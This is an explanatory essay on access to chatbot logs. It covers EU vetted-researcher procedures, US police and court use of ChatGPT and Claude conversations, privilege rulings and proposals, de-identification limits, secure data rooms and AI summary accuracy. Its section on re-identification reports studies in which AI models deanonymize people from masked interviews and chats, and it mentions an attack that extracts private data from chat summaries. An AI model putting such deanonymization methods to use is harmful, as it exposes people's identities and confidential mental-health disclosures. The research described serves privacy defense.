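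Separate apps such as Claude, Replika and Character.AI were not on the list of designated platforms in August. Researchers may find it easier to get logs from a chatbot inside a designated platform. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that the Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 into Grok, the chatbot built into X.

### One application, step by step

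Suppose a psychologist at Ghent University in Belgium wants to know whether ChatGPT's replies to adults who mention self-harm get worse as a conversation gets longer. Article 40 sets out the procedure for getting the logs, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) fills in the details.

| Stage | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The psychologist, through an EU web portal | None |
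| Decision | The Irish regulator sends OpenAI a request or explains its refusal | 80 working days, which it can extend |
| Objection | OpenAI may ask for changes | 15 days |
| Ruling | The Irish regulator accepts or rejects the changes | 15 days |
| Mediation, if OpenAI wants it and the regulator agrees | Both, with OpenAI paying | 5 working days to ask, 20 to start, 40 to finish |
| Access | OpenAI opens the data | The date set in the request |

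If she applied in mid-January 2027 and OpenAI used every stage, she would probably get the data around mid-September.

#### The applicant

A researcher first has to consider whether public data would be enough, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access* by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. Researchers, including those at nonprofits, can request public data directly from the company without being vetted. For ChatGPT, this might include the descriptions of custom versions that users have published, such as one that presents itself as a therapist, but not anyone's conversations with it.

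To get the conversations themselves, a researcher must prove that she works for a research organization, declare that she is independent of commercial interests relevant to the project, disclose her funding, and promise to publish the results free of charge. A grant from OpenAI might conflict with her declaration of independence. She must also describe the data, explain why she needs that amount and those dates, and set out the risks and her safeguards. For example, she might ask for 5,000 conversations from a six-month period, with both sides of the text, message times, model versions and any safety flags.

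The regulation's examples of data include engagement histories and records of content moderation. They don't include private conversations with a chatbot, but the list isn't exhaustive. OpenAI must publish a catalogue of the data it holds, and researchers can ask for data that isn't in the catalogue.

The researcher doesn't need the users' consent. GDPR allows research on health data in the public interest if the law provides suitable safeguards, and the Irish regulator has to check that she has identified a valid legal basis. Doing without consent avoids the bias of volunteer studies, but it means that a stranger may read someone's conversation about suicide without their agreement. Whether that is justified depends on how well the regulator enforces the safeguards.

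#### The national coordinator and the reasoned request

Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, the authority that supervises online services under the Act. The psychologist can apply to the Belgian coordinator or directly to the Irish one, Coimisiún na Meán. The Irish coordinator decides in either case, because OpenAI's European company is in Dublin. The Belgian coordinator would only forward the application with its initial assessment.

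If the Irish regulator approves, it sends OpenAI a "reasoned request" that gives the start and end dates of access, the form of access, and a summary of the project. The researcher does not have to negotiate with the company over the merit of her question.

#### The form of access

The regulator decides whether the researcher receives the data from OpenAI or works on it inside a secure environment that the data never leaves. Conversations about self-harm call for a secure environment, and a later section describes how these work. Either OpenAI or an outside organization may run the environment. An outside organization would be better, because OpenAI could otherwise see which of its failures she was examining.

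OpenAI must give the researcher the documents she needs to understand the data. It can't add its own conditions on how she handles personal data or forbid standard analysis tools, unless the request says so.

#### Grounds for refusal

The regulator can reject an application that doesn't meet the conditions. OpenAI can object only if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously weaken the security of the service or the protection of confidential information such as trade secrets. When it objects, it must propose an alternative. Commercial interests are a reason to change the form of access but don't automatically justify refusing it.

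The psychologist could lose some of the most important conversations because of the first ground. The regulation doesn't require a company to preserve anything while an application is pending, so under OpenAI's 30-day rule, chats that users deleted in the spring would be gone by September 2027. She might lose fewer if she asked for conversations that take place while her access is open.

#### Publication

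Once the regulator issues a request, it uses the portal to publish the topic, the company, a description of the data and the form of access. Anyone can therefore see that the study exists, and other researchers can copy an approach that worked.

The results must be free to read, but other scientists couldn't check them against the conversations. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that research on extremely sensitive data may not suit ordinary journal publication and may need new forms of peer review. The psychologist could at least publish her definitions, software, totals and error rates without quoting anyone.

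### How the first applications went

Goanta and Iamnitchi used the procedure to request data from TikTok. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar wanted to study paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator rejected the application on February 19, 2026 for failing five of seven criteria. They had not adequately justified the data and dates they requested or shown that they met the security requirements. They also failed to prove that they were researchers, although they worked full time at universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the regulator.

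They concluded that an application is a legal procedure, more like a court filing than a grant proposal. They advise involving the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. A psychologist who treats self-harm and has no such support could easily fail, even with a better research question than theirs.

PPC Land reports that researchers withdrew six of the eight applications that Germany's coordinator had received by the end of 2025. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, will probably have a long queue because it was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time of its *Researcher survey report* (2025). The European Commission met with the companies on May 19, 2026 to help launch the first requests (*Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation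 Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say that AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

### Whether the designation covers ordinary chats

If the designation covers only web searches, the Ghent study may not get conversations in which people tell ChatGPT they can't go on, because these usually don't involve a search.

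*Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) draws on reporting by Politico to set out the narrow reading of the Act, under which a request for the names of local election candidates should be covered but a conversation about whom to vote for may not be. OpenAI's user count is consistent with this reading. Its *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page reports 185.6 million monthly EU users for the six months to September 30, 2026, and counts only people who use ChatGPT's search features. Earlier designations also support the narrow reading. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine, and WhatsApp on the basis of users of its public Channels.

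Supporters of a broad reading can cite the European Commission's announcement, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026), which calls ChatGPT as a whole a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine and gives the Commission power to examine "any related system". Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could be such a system, since the Act requires a company to assess risks from its service and its related systems. Article 40 uses the same definition of risk, so if they are right, researchers could request the chats too.

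In *Between search and platform*, written before the designation, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) go further and would count every ChatGPT user towards the threshold, because ChatGPT automatically determines when to search and does so for about 46 percent of prompts. They also argue that ChatGPT meets the same need for information as a search engine even when it answers from its training alone. That argument holds for a question about side effects but is much weaker for a message that only expresses despair.

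The related-system argument seems better. ChatGPT searches and chats in the same conversation, and its model writes both kinds of reply, whereas Snapchat's private messages are separate from its public posts. No court or regulator appears to have settled the question. In December 2025, European lawmakers asked the Commission whether search and chat were one service or two (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmakers quiz commission over ChatGPT designation under platform rulebook*), and the announcement gives no clear answer.

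The psychologist could protect her study by asking for two sets of data, one of whole conversations in which ChatGPT searched at least once and one of conversations without a search. If OpenAI contested the second set, she could start on the first. Her results would then need a warning, because someone who asks ChatGPT to find a crisis line is probably more willing to seek help than someone who doesn't.

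### Counts instead of logs in the United States

US law has no equivalent of Article 40. Since 2021, Congress has considered a bill that would create one, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, but has not passed it. The FTC can demand information for its own studies, and in September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots that children may use. The agency normally publishes a general report on such studies and does not release the companies' confidential material.

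California has come closest to a regular reporting duty for chatbots. Its Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that respond in a humanlike way and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. That clearly describes Replika and arguably ChatGPT. From July 1, 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention:

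- how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year
- their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts
- their procedures for stopping the chatbot from discussing suicidal thoughts or actions with users

The reports can't include anything that identifies a user, and the office will publish the data on its website. The law gives researchers no right to see a conversation.

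The count will also be hard to interpret. Suppose two apps of the same size report 40,000 and 4,000 referrals. The first may have more suicidal users, or it may show a hotline number whenever somebody types "die". The second may be failing to detect most of its users in crisis. One person who sees the notice 50 times adds as much to the total as 50 people who see it once. The count doesn't show whether anyone called the hotline, or what the chatbot wrote next. Researchers could still follow one company's figure from year to year, as long as the company's description of its procedures shows when it changed how it detects risk.

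## When police and opponents in court obtain logs

Any log that could help a user, a clinician or a family can also be used against the user. A teenager identified in court filings as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube in 2023, arguing that their apps had addicted him and damaged his mental health. Defense lawyers put his ChatGPT conversations into the public record. In one from October 2024, R.K.C., then 14, wrote that his father had told him he would get a million-dollar settlement and had asked what would make him happy if that didn't. He asked ChatGPT what his father meant.

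A Washington Post review of public records and local news found 12 cases in the past two years, including his, in which chatbot logs surfaced in court (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026, *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*). The true number is probably higher, because police and civil litigants don't have to show a court everything they obtain. Five of the cases show how much they vary.

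| User | What he wrote to the chatbot | How others got it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R.K.C. | Questions about his family and his lawsuit | Defense lawyers obtained it during his own lawsuit | Three companies settled; his lawyers dropped the claim against Meta |
| Darren Zhou, Florida | Plans to rape and kill his ex-girlfriend and to harm himself, according to police | OpenAI told the FBI | Guilty plea, eight years' probation |
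| Ryan Schaefer, Missouri | That he had smashed several cars, and whether anyone could know | He let police search his phone | Guilty plea, five years' probation |
| A tire salesman, Michigan | Whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted | His lawyer offered a search of his devices | The judge awarded his former employer legal fees |
| Bradley Heppner, New York | Possible defenses to a fraud charge | The FBI seized his devices under a warrant | Convicted in May 2026 |

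Zhou had also sent his ex-girlfriend anonymous threatening texts, and police said his chats made the threats more credible. Few people would object to using the log that way, but the case would be much harder if he had typed the same fantasies and never contacted her. In another incident, OpenAI told the FBI about a man in Brazil who wanted to hire someone to kill him and his eight-year-old son. His messages, which were partly about suicide, led the Brazilian authorities to arrest him.

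### Demands on the company

US police use different legal tools to get different parts of the record. They can usually get a subpoena without a judge's approval, but for a search warrant they must persuade a judge that the search will probably turn up evidence of a crime. OpenAI (2025) requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives police the text of chats, but gives them account details, such as a name or payment history, in response to a subpoena.

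The companies publish how many government requests they receive.

| Company and period | Requests for chats or files | Accounts affected | Requests for account details | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 | 17 disclosed | 57 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 | 84 disclosed | 224 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | Not given with the totals | 620 | 28 |
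| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 | 8 requested | 20 | 0 |

Requests for the content of ChatGPT conversations therefore rose about elevenfold in 18 months, according to OpenAI's earlier report and its *Trust & transparency* page. They are still rare, as the 84 accounts amount to about one in ten million of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users in 2025. In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in only 62 of the 75 content cases and one of the ten emergencies. It doesn't explain why it disclosed nothing in the others, but it may have rejected some requests and found no matching account for others.

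These figures understate how often police read chats because they leave out tips that the company volunteers and chats that police find on phones. OpenAI reports national security demands separately, and only as a range of 0 to 249. Anthropic also received seven requests to preserve data from 29 accounts, and some of those requests may lead to warrants.

The warrant requirement rests partly on the Stored Communications Act, which may not cover chatbots. If other judges share Jacqueline Corley's doubts that it does, users will depend on company policy and the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. Courts have traditionally held that people give up their privacy in information they voluntarily hand to a business, such as bank records. But a federal appeals court required a warrant for stored email in 2010, and the Supreme Court required one for phone location records in 2018. A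 conversation about suicide seems much closer to an email than to a bank statement, so courts would probably require a warrant for it too.

Private litigants have more difficulty getting logs from the company than police do. OpenAI (2026) accepts civil demands only through California courts, needs an identifier such as an email address to find the account, and notifies the user where it legally can. It may also object if the litigant hasn't first tried to get the chats from the user. In a divorce, the husband's lawyer would normally ask the wife for her chats before going to OpenAI. If the lawyer went to OpenAI first, the notice would give her time to ask a judge to block the demand.

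### Phones and laptops

Police often don't need to ask the company for logs. Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told Waldvogel and De Vynck that most people consent when officers ask to look through their phones. Police woke Schaefer, then a student, and he agreed to a search. They found messages he had sent ChatGPT at 3:47 a.m. on the night of the damage.

People in the United States can generally refuse to let police search their phones without a warrant, but that is hard to remember in a crisis. Suppose officers come to check on a man whose sister fears he is suicidal, and one of them asks for his phone. He may think the officer wants to find someone to call, but handing it over could expose three years of chats about his drug use. He could instead find his sister's number himself or show the officer one conversation.

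A patient who downloads her whole history to show her psychiatrist two conversations leaves another full copy on her laptop, where police could obtain it with a search warrant. If she isn't expecting a lawsuit or an investigation, she can delete the file after the appointment.

### Discovery from the user

In a US civil case, each side can demand relevant material from the other before trial, in a stage called discovery. A court can usually make users hand over what is in any account they can open. People who sue over psychological harm are especially exposed to these demands because their state of mind is part of the case. R.K.C. claimed that apps had harmed his mental health, which gave the companies a reason to ask what he had written about his mood and family. Someone suing an employer for harassment or seeking custody of a child could face similar requests.

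A user's lawyer can ask the court to limit a demand to certain dates or subjects, or ask the judge to read disputed passages privately first. The Michigan salesman's lawyer instead volunteered a complete search of his client's devices to show that the salesman had nothing to hide. The employer found the question about Yahoo, and the judge called the salesman's conduct "compelling evidence" that he had deliberately held back information.

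A person who expects a lawsuit must keep the relevant records, just as a company must, and deleting chats at that point makes their situation worse. A woman planning to sue a chatbot company over her delusions, for example, must keep the conversations that embarrass her as well as those that help her case.

### The privilege for psychotherapy

A privilege is a rule that lets someone keep certain conversations out of evidence even when they are relevant. It is stronger than a duty of confidentiality, which a court order can usually override.

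The US federal privilege for therapy comes from a lawsuit over a police shooting. In 1991 Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer in Illinois, shot and killed Ricky Allen while answering a call about a fight. Allen's family sued and asked for the notes of about 50 counseling sessions that Redmond had with a clinical social worker after the shooting. Redmond and the social worker refused to hand them over. The trial judge told the jurors they could presume that the notes would have hurt Redmond's case, and they awarded the family $545,000.

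In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that federal courts cannot force disclosure of confidential conversations between a licensed psychotherapist and a patient during diagnosis or treatment. The majority reasoned that therapy depends on trust, and that courts would gain little evidence by refusing a privilege because patients would then not make the admissions their opponents want. It also declined to let judges weigh each case separately, because patients need to know in advance whether they are protected. It left room for an exception if a therapist could prevent serious harm only by disclosing. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, asked why therapists should have a privilege that mothers do not.

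The argument about trust could apply to chatbots too, since some people tell them things they would tell nobody else. But the Court's rule covers licensed professionals. Chatbots are not licensed, and their makers owe users none of a therapist's professional duties. Laura Abelson, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, told Waldvogel and De Vynck that courts are very unlikely to treat such conversations as privileged.

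The privilege might not have protected R.K.C. anyway. Patients who sue over serious psychological harm often lose the privilege, because courts consider it unfair to claim an injury while withholding evidence about it. English law has no privilege for therapy, so judges there weigh the patient's privacy against the need for evidence.

### The Heppner ruling

The closest case to a test of whether privilege covers chatbot conversations involves legal advice. Heppner, a financial executive, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a fraud investigation. He worked through possible defenses with Claude, which his lawyers had not suggested, and later shared the results with his lawyers. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges.

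Judge Jed Rakoff let prosecutors read them. Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, found that the exchanges failed at least two of the three requirements for attorney-client privilege:

- **A lawyer.** Claude is not one. Rakoff added, quoting Robbins, in *Against an AI Privilege*, that every recognized privilege requires "a trusting human relationship".
- **Confidentiality.** Anthropic's privacy policy told users that the company collected their messages, trained its models on them and might disclose them to others, including government authorities.
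- **The purpose of getting legal advice.** Rakoff thought this a closer question. But Heppner's lawyers hadn't told him to use Claude, and Claude disclaims giving legal advice.

Rakoff also rejected protection under the work-product doctrine, which shields material prepared for a lawsuit, because Heppner had not written the documents at his lawyers' request.

In *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, law professors Roth and Wexler argue that he misapplied existing law. They point out that the federal rules expressly protect documents that parties prepare themselves. Courts also extend attorney-client privilege to outsiders, such as interpreters and accountants, who are needed for the lawyer to help the client, even when the client chose them. They also argue that a company's use of chats for training should not defeat confidentiality if the user took reasonable steps to keep them private.

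Roth and Wexler's argument is strongest on work-product protection. Courts in Michigan and Colorado have protected chatbot material prepared by people representing themselves. One court reasoned, in a passage quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), that the opposite rule would "nullify work-product protection in nearly every modern drafting environment". Roth and Wexler accept that Heppner might have lost even under their test. Their argument also wouldn't help most people who tell a chatbot about depression, because attorney-client privilege and work-product protection exist for legal help or a lawsuit.

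Privilege also doesn't stop police from seizing a log. In June 2026 another federal judge in New York refused to block a warrant to OpenAI for a defendant's ChatGPT prompts, although the defendant claimed they were privileged. Courts can still appoint someone to remove privileged passages before investigators read the rest.

### Whether a therapist's copy is protected

Suppose a woman tells her therapist that she has had thoughts of harming her baby, and shows him the ChatGPT conversation in which she first wrote about them. What she says in the session is privileged, but the conversation on OpenAI's servers is not, because that conversation was not with a therapist.

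The copy of a chatbot log in a therapist's file probably gains little legal protection from being there. Heppner argued that he had given his notes to his lawyers, and Rakoff replied that unprivileged communications are not "alchemically changed" by being shared with counsel. The same reasoning should apply to therapists. Roth and Wexler compare a chatbot confession to a diary entry. If a client confesses to his lawyer and also writes the confession in his diary, the conversation with the lawyer stays privileged, but police can use the diary.

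A court might still protect the therapist's copy of the logs, since the messages the patient chose to bring could reveal what they discussed. This would help the patient little, because her opponent could ask her or OpenAI for the same text.

Some patients do the opposite and describe their therapy sessions to a chatbot afterwards, to go over what the therapist said, which may be riskier. Rakoff thought that Heppner had waived any privilege in information from his lawyers by typing it into Claude. Roth and Wexler's diary example suggests that the conversation with the therapist would stay protected, but even on their view the patient has created an unprivileged account of it. Therapists can make the same mistake. Erin Prest, a partner at McCarter & English, says courts have indicated that a doctor who enters a patient's information into the open version of ChatGPT appears to destroy the privilege.

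A patient would have a much better claim to privilege for conversations with a chatbot that a therapist assigned as part of treatment, under a contract that keeps the conversations confidential. Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent. The same argument could work for therapy, but no court appears to have decided whether it does.

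### Proposals for an AI privilege

Since 2025, Sam Altman has called for conversations with AI to be protected like those with a doctor or lawyer. Simple Justice's *Chatbot, The Snitch* (2025) quotes a more detailed proposal by the historian Nils Gilman. Under his proposal, users could mark a session as protected, or claim the privilege later if they had been seeking counsel or "emotional processing". Chats used to plan or commit a crime would stay available under a judge's supervision.

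Gilman would also require the company to disclose when it reasonably believes a user is an immediate danger or "has already caused harm". This goes well beyond what the law requires of therapists, who can generally keep a patient's past crimes secret, except in matters such as child abuse. If a man confessed to a chatbot that he had once hit his wife, the privilege could require the company to report him.

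Arizona's House Bill 2410 would have made a conversation with an AI privileged whenever the same conversation with a human professional would be. It passed the state House in February 2026, but a Senate committee held it in March and it died in June, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. Federal judges could create a privilege for AI conversations without Congress, as the Supreme Court did for therapy, but the law firm Ifrah Law expects full recognition in federal court to be a long way off.

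*Simple Justice*, a criminal law blog, argues that people already confide in chatbots without any privilege, so a new privilege would deprive courts of evidence but would not make people much more candid. This is the best objection, because it directly attacks the reasoning in *Jaffee*. OpenAI's estimate that more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning supports it. But those people may not know that anyone else could read their chats, and more of them may hold back as cases like R.K.C.'s become familiar. *Simple Justice* would rather warn users that their chats can be used in court, and accepts that this would deter some of them. A warning is fair, but it would be hardest on people who have nobody else to talk to.

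*AI Privilege*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that it is hard to justify hiding chats from courts while the company that holds them can use them for training or advertising. It suggests that a credible privilege might also have to bar the company from looking at the chats. A privilege could also let people hide ordinary business documents from opponents by running them through a chatbot.

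#### Who should be able to claim it

The greatest danger for bereaved families is that a company could use a privilege meant for users to protect itself. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, only OpenAI argued for keeping the dead shooter's chats secret. A privilege would have strengthened its argument and might still have applied, since the US Supreme Court ruled in 1998 that attorney-client privilege survives the client's death.

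Giving the privilege to the user alone solves part of the problem, as cases from earlier sections show.

| Who wants the log | If the company can claim the privilege | If only the user or the user's estate can |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine's parents, suing over his death | OpenAI could resist | They could waive it as his successors |
| The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her | OpenAI could resist | The son's estate would decide |
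| The San Francisco woman suing OpenAI over a stalker's chats | OpenAI could resist | The stalker could refuse |
| The companies R.K.C. sued | OpenAI could object to a subpoena | He could refuse, but would probably lose because he sued over his mental health |

The user's control works well for the Raines but badly for people whom a user has hurt. In *Jaffee*, the Allen family likewise never got to use the notes from Redmond's therapy. But Redmond was protecting her own confidences, while a chatbot company sued over what its product wrote would be protecting itself. Similarly, lawyers generally can't use a client's privilege to block that client's malpractice claim.

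A better privilege would stop opponents from using a chat against the person who wrote it, but the company could never invoke it in a case about its own chatbot. A judge could release the relevant passages to Adams's estate or the stalked woman and forbid their use for anything else. Police would still need an exception for threats like Zhou's. The privilege would protect someone in a custody dispute who had told a chatbot about her depression, but a judge would need the power to read the log if a child might be in danger.

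#### Keeping less instead

New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607, introduced in October 2026 and still in committee in mid-November, would restrict companies' use of chats for advertising, training and profiling and generally require them to delete chats after two years (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). Police and opponents in court would then have fewer old chats to demand. Many states also allow two years for a wrongful death claim, so relatives who sue near the deadline would have almost no time to obtain the chats. The bill would also make companies liable for injuries even if they had taken all reasonable care, so families would depend less on internal records to prove carelessness.

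Companies could run the chatbot in a sealed system whose contents their own staff can't read. They would have nothing readable to give to police or a divorcing spouse, though copies on the user's phone would remain. But reviewers couldn't read a suicidal user's conversation before alerting a trusted contact, and a father in the Raines' position who couldn't unlock his son's phone couldn't get the log from the company either.

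## Safeguards for reading a log, with a worked example

Most logs will stay readable, so people with a good reason to open one need ways to avoid exposing more than that reason requires.

The first step is to ask for the log to be preserved, so that nothing is deleted while people decide who may read it. This fails if the request comes too late. Preservation can also become permanent, so whoever makes the request should name an end date.

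### Limiting and reviewing requests

Limiting a reader to certain dates or topics keeps the rest of the log private. A date limit is easy to apply, but it helps only if somebody knows when the trouble began, which is often what the reader wants to find out. Topic limits rely on searches, and a search for "suicide" will miss a message about "going to sleep for good". Moore and colleagues warn about such euphemisms, and they had to revise their software many times before it could tell role-play from sincere statements reasonably well. A reader can often start with only the message times and use them to choose which nights to read.

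Independent review stops worried parents, companies and ambitious researchers from approving their own requests. Under the EU's rules for vetted researchers, the national regulator can consult privacy authorities and independent experts before it decides. Review fails when the reviewer hears only the applicant's side. It can also be too slow for a hospital ward, which could instead ask a second, on-call psychiatrist who isn't treating the patient to approve or refuse the request.

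### Why removing names is not enough

De-identification software can be accurate on each detail and still fail on most long documents. *Morpheus* (2026) describes a program that removed 96.59 percent of the names, dates and other identifiers in 500 Greek clinical notes. Even so, 42 percent of the notes kept at least one, and 10.4 percent kept one linked to the patient. Each note had about 16 identifiers, and if the program misses each one independently, the chance that at least one survives is

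1 − 0.966¹⁶ ≈ 0.43

which is almost exactly what happened. At the same accuracy, a log with 200 identifiers would almost certainly keep some. Chat is also harder to clean than clinical notes. According to *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), Presidio, a widely used Microsoft tool, missed 159 names in tutoring transcripts. It also made the opposite mistake, and more than 99 percent of the "driver's license numbers" it flagged were something else. In a patient's log, the same mistake could remove a drug dose.

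Perfect removal of names would still leave the life story. Suppose a woman in a city of 500,000 adults mentions over several months that she is a paramedic, has a twin and lost her father in the spring. If one adult in 500 is a paramedic, one in 40 has a twin and one in 50 lost a father that spring, the number of people who fit is about

500,000 ÷ 500 ÷ 40 ÷ 50 = 0.5

These proportions are invented, but they show how three ordinary facts can leave only one plausible person. A chatbot's follow-up questions encourage users to supply such facts. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) examines the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and reports personal information in 34.5 percent of users' messages.

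#### How often AI can put the name back

Matching such clues with public records once took a person hours, but AI models that search the web now do it quickly. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) identified users of an online forum and participants in anonymized interviews with high precision. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) identified six of 24 scientists from interviews about their use of AI.

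In the largest test so far, *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 artificial interviews, each based on public facts about a real person, and asked AI models to name the person. The five best set-ups named the right person in 47 to 48 percent of the interviews. Wen and Li then tried several defenses on 143 interviews in which at least one model had already identified the person.

| What they did to the text | Average success of 12 model set-ups |
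|---|---|
| Nothing further | 75.1% |
| Masked names with Presidio | 62.0% |
| Masked names and paraphrased | 45.9% |
| Replaced personal details with false ones | 34.2% |
| Left the text alone but told the models to protect privacy | 21.6% |

After the names were masked, at least one model still identified 85.3 percent of the 143 people. Telling a model to respect privacy works only if its user wants privacy respected. Even then, in 37 percent of the cases where the models withheld a name, they had already found it.

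These rates would be lower for most patients, because Wen and Li chose people who had publicly identified themselves on Reddit and had web pages about them. When they tried to identify people in 1,250 real interviews, they matched only 43, or 3.4 percent, and could not be certain of those matches. But at that rate, a dataset of 10,000 logs would expose about 340 people. Models also sometimes name the wrong person, which could link a stranger to someone else's psychosis.

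There is less direct evidence on chatbot logs. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave a model 30 ChatGPT conversations with the names masked. The model correctly named one person by combining a rough location, a job, a research topic and the timing of events. The logs came from a group of at most 12 people, so the researchers could check the answer. One success can't show how often the method works, but it shows that the method can work on ordinary chats.

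Someone who already holds a person's earlier chats can also compare them with the anonymous ones to identify that person. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, matched at least one anonymous conversation to the right person for 50 to 75 percent of a small group of programmers, but for only about 10 percent of general users. They also wrongly matched up to 10 percent of people whose earlier chats they didn't have, so a match would be poor evidence of a general user's identity. Software that rewrote the text to hide its style made almost no difference.

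#### Changing the story

Replacing identifying details with false ones protects people better than masking, but it can ruin the log as evidence. Lim and Kim (2026), in *Anonpsy*, point out that a language model freely rewriting a psychiatric history may turn a patient's fear of persecution into a belief in his own greatness, which could change the diagnosis. Their program first maps the symptoms, treatments and their timing, then alters only the surrounding life events. On 90 published teaching cases, it kept the diagnosis largely intact and made the patients harder to recognize, but a rambling log of several thousand messages would be a much harder test.

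Researchers can also publish less. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a Stanford trial whose team scanned 17,930 chat turns and found no direct identifiers. The team still paraphrases participants instead of quoting them and keeps the transcripts to itself, because schools, employers and friends' first names can identify people. This caution seems right. Removing names is worth doing because it stops a casual reader from recognizing someone, but a log without names is still private. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) also concludes that protection has to come mainly from collecting less and controlling access.

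### Secure data rooms

A secure data room is a computer system in which approved researchers can analyze data but can't take it away. Health researchers already use them, for example OpenSAFELY in England. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) lists the usual features, including strict control over what enters and leaves, a two-step login, and a separate check of every result before release. Because the room prevents copying, a researcher's stolen laptop contains none of the data.

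SafeInsights, a US hub for education research, goes further and doesn't let researchers see the records. According to *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models* (2026), researchers write their analysis code using artificial examples and send it to the organization that holds the data. Staff there review and run the code, then check the totals before sending them back. Like the Sentinel System for health data, this method is better suited to counts, such as how often users write after midnight, than to judgments about what a message means.

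A data room can't stop readers from remembering what they read. A researcher from a small town may recognize her neighbor in a log, and the rules should require her to stop reading and report it. Results can also reveal private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes an attack that extracts it from machine-written summaries of grouped chats, the kind that Anthropic's Clio system produces. The people checking the results therefore need to look at summaries as carefully as at quotations. Data rooms also do little for a single patient whose log is read by a doctor or mother, because they already know whose it is.

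### Summaries in place of transcripts

A two-page summary could tell a psychiatrist what she needs to know and spare the patient having a stranger read eight months of chats. But AI summaries get worse as conversations get longer and more tangled. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,800 conversations. GPT-5's summaries were the most complete, capturing 81.7 percent of the key facts overall, and the conversations supported 96.4 percent of its statements. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro captured 80 percent of the key facts in medical consultations but only about 62 percent in long meetings. Newer models probably do better, but the longest conversation in the test had 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words), and a heavy user's log can be many times longer.

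Some errors in AI summaries matter more in psychiatry than elsewhere. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of having people check summaries of 192 short conversations between humans and an AI. Of the summaries, 29.7 percent left out a whole turn, most often from the middle of the conversation, and 20.8 percent stated a speaker's claim as fact. A summary of a psychotic patient's log could therefore state that his neighbors were following him. By a strict standard that counted any changed or added meaning, 70.3 percent contained an invention. The summaries came from an older model, Llama 3.3, so the exact rates are out of date.

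*Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test on real long histories. It used donated logs from 22 people, with a median of 364 chat sessions each. Reviewers judged 83.6 percent of the facts that software extracted about the users to be faithful and 82.5 percent of the combined summaries to be a good fit, but they often disagreed with each other. This test also used Llama 3.3.

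The most favorable evidence comes from psychosis clinics. Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, found that 93.3 percent of the machine-written reports they checked were fully accurate and that none left out a safety concern. In 2.7 percent, the model invented something that affected the patient's score, usually that a symptom caused distress. When its scores differed most from the researchers', it had often counted ordinary experiences as symptoms, such as mistrust after being badly treated. The model worked from half-hour sections of interviews in which a trained person asked about one symptom at a time, which are much easier to summarize than a chat log.

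A smaller German study, *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews* (Gülegen, Haaf and colleagues, 2026), compared AI and clinician reports on six simulated interviews. The AI reports were 78 percent accurate and the clinicians' reports were 94 percent accurate. Omissions may be more dangerous than false statements in practice, because a reader can check what a report says but may never notice what it leaves out. Physicians in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* complained of missing or confusing information more often than of invented facts. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* reports that AI note-takers most often left out patients' stresses and social circumstances, which are much of what a psychiatrist would want from a log. Clinicians make mistakes too, and in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*,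 raters preferred the AI's summary of a patient's record in 25 of 70 cases.

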